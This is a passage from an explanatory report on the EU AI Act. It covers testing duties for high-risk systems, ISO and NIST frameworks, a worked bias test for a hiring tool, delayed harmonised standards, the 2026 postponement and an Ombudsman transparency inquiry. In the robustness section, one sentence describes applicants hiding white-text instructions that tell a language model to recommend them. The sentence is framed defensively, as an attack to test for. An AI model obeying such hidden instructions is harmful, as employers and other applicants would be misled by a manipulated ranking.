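METR could examine Anthropic's evidence only because Anthropic agreed, and most testing of AI is still voluntary. The European Union's AI Act will make testing compulsory for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and welfare. It requires providers, the companies that develop and sell these systems, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The Act leaves the details to technical standards, most of which are unfinished.

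### Voluntary frameworks

NIST's framework is the best-known voluntary guide. It has four functions, which a hospital could apply to a sepsis alarm. Governing means deciding who is responsible for the alarm and who may switch it off. Mapping means working out what the alarm is for, which patients it will score and how it could harm them. Measuring means testing it. Managing means acting on the results, for instance by changing the threshold. NIST doesn't certify anyone, and a hospital could carry out all four functions but still set the pass mark for its tests far too low.

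An organisation can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. To qualify, it needs an AI policy, clear responsibilities, procedures for assessing risks, and regular internal audits. An outside auditor checks that these exist and that staff follow them. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI, not how well its models perform. An auditor might ask whether a software company tests its sepsis model and investigates complaints. But the standard sets no minimum AUC, so a well-run company can be certified even if its model performs poorly.

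The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. It found that the standard and the Act have basic differences in purpose and in what they mean by "risk". ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include a company's commercial objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm.

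### What the Act requires

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples, including software that sorts CVs, scores borrowers or identifies people remotely by their faces. The category covers credit scores like CK's and probably welfare models like Smart Check. Three articles correspond most closely to fairness, transparency and robustness:

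- Article 10 requires training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider has to look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them.
- Article 13 requires instructions for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. They have to give the system's purpose, its limits, its accuracy and the measure of accuracy used. Where appropriate, they also have to report how well it works for particular groups.
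- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It covers faults and changes in the surroundings as well as deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples.

None of these articles sets a numerical threshold. Article 10 also doesn't specify which of the fairness criteria that conflicted in the COMPAS dispute to use. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance, but the Act lets them choose the thresholds.

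Testing for bias may require data on people's ethnicity or religion, which European privacy law generally restricts. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias when strictly necessary. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amends the Act to extend this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. This change is sensible because a deployer can introduce bias through the way it uses a system, and it can't measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to each.

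### A hiring tool from risk assessment to monitoring

Suppose a company builds a tool that reads CVs and shortlists applicants for sales jobs. The company first lists the ways the tool could do harm, including through foreseeable misuse. The tool might reject good applicants who took time off to raise children, or an employer might use it to hire engineers. The company removes the risks it can, adds controls for others and warns employers about the rest.

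If the company trains the tool on past hiring decisions, the tool may learn the managers' prejudices, as Amazon's program did. For its test, the company therefore asks experienced recruiters to judge CVs with the names removed. They find 300 qualified men and 300 qualified women. Before running the test, the company decides that the tool's rejection rates for qualified men and qualified women may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

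The tool rejects 45 of the men (15%) and 66 of the women (22%), a gap of 7 points. That is below the 10-point limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 13, so the true gap could be over the limit. With the same measured gap, the company would need about 1,300 qualified applicants of each sex to rule that out. The Act doesn't settle whether the whole interval has to be below the limit for the tool to pass, whether 10 points was a reasonable limit, or whether the company should have compared shortlisting rates instead.

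To test robustness, the company can reword CVs without changing their content and save them in different formats. It should also expect attacks, such as applicants using white text on a white page to hide instructions for a language model to recommend them.

The company records its design choices, data and test results in a technical file. It also writes the instructions for employers and designs the tool to keep logs automatically and to let a person overrule it. Then it carries out a conformity assessment, checking the tool and the company's own quality management system against the Act. If both pass, the company signs a declaration, applies the CE mark (the usual European sign of conformity) and registers the tool in an EU database.

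After the sale, the company must collect evidence of how the tool performs and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. A substantial change to the tool requires a new assessment. Employers must also appoint a competent person to oversee the tool and tell applicants that they are using it. An applicant rejected on the basis of the tool's output can ask the employer to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions in which a person took part, if the decision seriously affects the applicant.

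### When a provider may assess itself

Nobody outside the company has to check the hiring tool before employers use it. Providers also assess their own systems for most of the Act's other listed uses, including credit scoring, education and welfare.

The main exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition. A provider may assess its biometric system itself only if it has fully applied the relevant official standards. Otherwise an independent organisation called a notified body must examine the system, or a public authority must if the system is for the police. Medical devices and other regulated products are assessed under their own laws, often with an outside assessor.

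Facial recognition needs an outside check while the standards are unfinished, but once they are complete, a vendor can avoid that check by following them. A weak standard could therefore be worse than none. In Britain, which the Act does not cover, the best public evidence of bias in the police's face searches came from an outside laboratory.

Self-assessment is quick and doesn't depend on a small supply of qualified assessors, and a provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the company that chooses the limit also runs the test and judges the result. Authorities can demand the technical file, so how well self-assessment works depends largely on how often they do.

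### Why the Act leaves the details to standards

Since 1985, European legislators have set "essential requirements" for products and left the technical details to standards, which engineers can revise without a new law. This approach is especially necessary for the AI Act, because a single law covers exam scoring, surgical robots and border control.

The Commission asked two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC), to write the standards. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts them. The Commission then reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A provider that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity".

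If the hiring company had followed an approved standard on bias, a regulator would presume that it had met the parts of Article 10 that the standard covers, but could still act on evidence to the contrary. Without a standard, the company can still show compliance, but it has to justify every choice itself. However, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* observes that following harmonised standards can in practice be the only way to show compliance with EU product law.

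The European Commission's 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC limits the presumption to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". A company that follows only a standard on keeping logs, for example, gets no presumption that its system is accurate.

### The standards so far

The standards are very late. CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

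They responded by trying to speed up. On 30 September 2025, their technical board decided to postpone new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The next month, the board assigned small groups of experts to finish the most delayed drafts and let standards skip the usual final vote if they did well in public consultation.

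CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that the standard has given a presumption of conformity since 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

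The table below combines these sources with Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list published by Luxembourg's standards authorities in July.

| Subject | Standard | Article of the Act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | In the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| Risk management | EN 18228 | 9 | In development |
| Quality of data sets | EN 18284 | 10 | In development |
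| Bias | EN 18283 | 10 | In development |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | EN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | 12, 13, 14 | In development |
| Accuracy | EN 18229, part 4 | 15 | Project begun August 2026 |
| Robustness | EN 18229, part 5 | 15 | Project begun August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | EN 18282 | 15 | In development |

The new standard EN 18286 gives providers a clearer way to meet Article 17, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". EN 18286 describes how a company should organise its work. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it can't show whether a hiring tool rejects too many qualified women.

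The standards that matter most for that question are further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project page from the German standards organisation, dates the start of the accuracy project to 4 August 2026, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. EN 18286 reached the Official Journal almost a year after its public consultation began at the end of October 2025. At that pace, the accuracy and robustness drafts would have to enter consultation by about mid-December 2026 to be approved before the first high-risk duties apply, and even then providers would have no time to adopt them.

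The AI agents discussed earlier run on general-purpose models, which the Act covers under separate rules. The Commission had not requested standards for these models by October 2026. It refers their developers to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

### The postponement

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus proposal on privacy law. The European Parliament approved the AI regulation on 16 June and the Council of the EU (2026) on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.

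The Commission had proposed starting the duties once standards and other support were ready, and by the two new dates at the latest. The final text fixes the dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the duties will start whether or not the standards exist. If the standards are late again, the Commission can write substitutes called common specifications. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance.

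### Too much burden or too little protection

Companies complain that complying with the Act costs too much. In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. But a study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A large software company probably has such a system already, but a start-up with one hiring tool may have to build one.

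The preamble to the amending regulation accepts part of the complaint, stating that late standards and late national arrangements made the burden "heavier than expected". The regulation also simplifies paperwork for small and medium-sized firms and slightly larger companies, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

A careful provider would do much of what the Act requires anyway. A company that sells a hiring tool without comparing its results for men and women saves money by putting applicants at risk of unfair treatment. Uncertainty is a better objection to the Act than the work it requires, since a company that can't tell how much testing is enough may do far too much or give up on the product. Finished standards would reduce that uncertainty more than weaker duties would.

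Other critics say the postponement weakens protection. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit and law enforcement among the areas affected. The delay is 16 months for job applicants, but it will last much longer for some tools because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using a tool sold in November 2027 for years without it having to comply. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

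According to its preamble, the regulation is not intended to lower protection, and it adds a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. Privacy and discrimination law also still apply to hiring tools. But an applicant can hardly sue over a bias she doesn't know about, and the Act would have required the provider to look for it. The delay is therefore a loss, and it would be easier to justify if the EU had used the time since 2023 to finish the standards.

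### Private bodies and closed meetings

How much a hiring tool's rejection rates should be allowed to differ between men and women is partly a question of equality, which engineers have no special authority to settle. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about leaving such questions to private organisations. It said large technology companies dominate the work on standards, and asked for the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings to be made public.

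The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. She noted in her letter that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones, and that the EU's highest court treats harmonised standards as part of EU law.

The Commission replied that it keeps control of the outcome. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work as observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission can refuse to approve a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one after approval. The Commission also funds groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment in standards work, though the €366,000 a year for trade unions covers every subject, not just AI.

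These checks on a bad standard are useful, but they come late, and the Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with technical content that meets the law's requirements. If the law requires only what is "appropriate", a wide range of limits could meet that requirement.

In response to the charge that industry dominates the committee, the Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is some evidence against the charge, but the Commission holds no official figures, and the committee's platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The public cannot check whether an "independent" expert is a consultant with technology companies as clients.

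The rules of CEN and CENELEC require working documents to stay inside the organisations, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else took part in unofficial discussions. The Commission argued that it has to refuse requests for drafts and minutes because disclosure would harm the organisations' commercial interests, and that anyone can comment on a draft during the public consultation. It also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups to the committee, arguing that their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs.

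That last argument doesn't justify secrecy. An AI company's engineer can help write a standard and still say publicly who pays her. Protecting sales of finished standards doesn't require hiding a list of names either. The court ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to harmonised standards that are part of EU law. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* points out that the court left open whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants.

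Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) finds no maladministration and accepts that the Commission reviews the standards properly. Anjinho still suggested that the Commission use its influence to make the drafting more open. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced this two days later. The Commission doesn't have to follow her suggestions.

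### Whether a general standard can set thresholds

Some standards do contain pass marks. The international standard for home blood-glucose meters, ISO 15197, requires 95% of readings to fall within 15% of a laboratory result, or within 15 milligrams per decilitre when glucose is low. A fixed pass mark works here because every meter measures the same thing for the same purpose, and doctors know roughly what size of error is dangerous.

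A general AI standard has neither advantage. Far more false alarms are tolerable when they lead a nurse to check a patient than when they lead a court to detain someone, so a single minimum accuracy for every high-risk system would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

Fairness criteria also conflict with one another. Hiring has a well-known numerical test, the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978. They generally treated a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of discrimination. If a tool shortlists 30% of men, it would have to shortlist at least 24% of women to pass. Anyone can check this, but the rule doesn't account for who was qualified, and with few applicants a fair tool can fail by chance. A company might also treat 24% as a target and stop looking for bias once it got there.

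A general standard can still regulate how providers choose and test their limits. It could require a provider to justify its measure and limit before seeing results, to test on data from the intended setting and to report results for each group. It could also require the whole confidence interval to fall within the limit. These rules would suit both a hiring tool and a face-matching system, and would prevent a provider from picking whichever measure makes its product look best.

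Under the Commission's own checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should contain reproducible tests. A standard that lets the provider set the limit can contain reproducible tests but still leaves some room for arbitrary choices, so it may not satisfy the checklist. The numerical limits will have to come from narrower standards for particular uses, or from regulators willing to state publicly what gap between men and women they will accept. Meanwhile, under a rule about confidence intervals, the invented hiring company would fail its test because the gap could be as large as 13 points. It would have to improve the tool or test it on more people before selling it.
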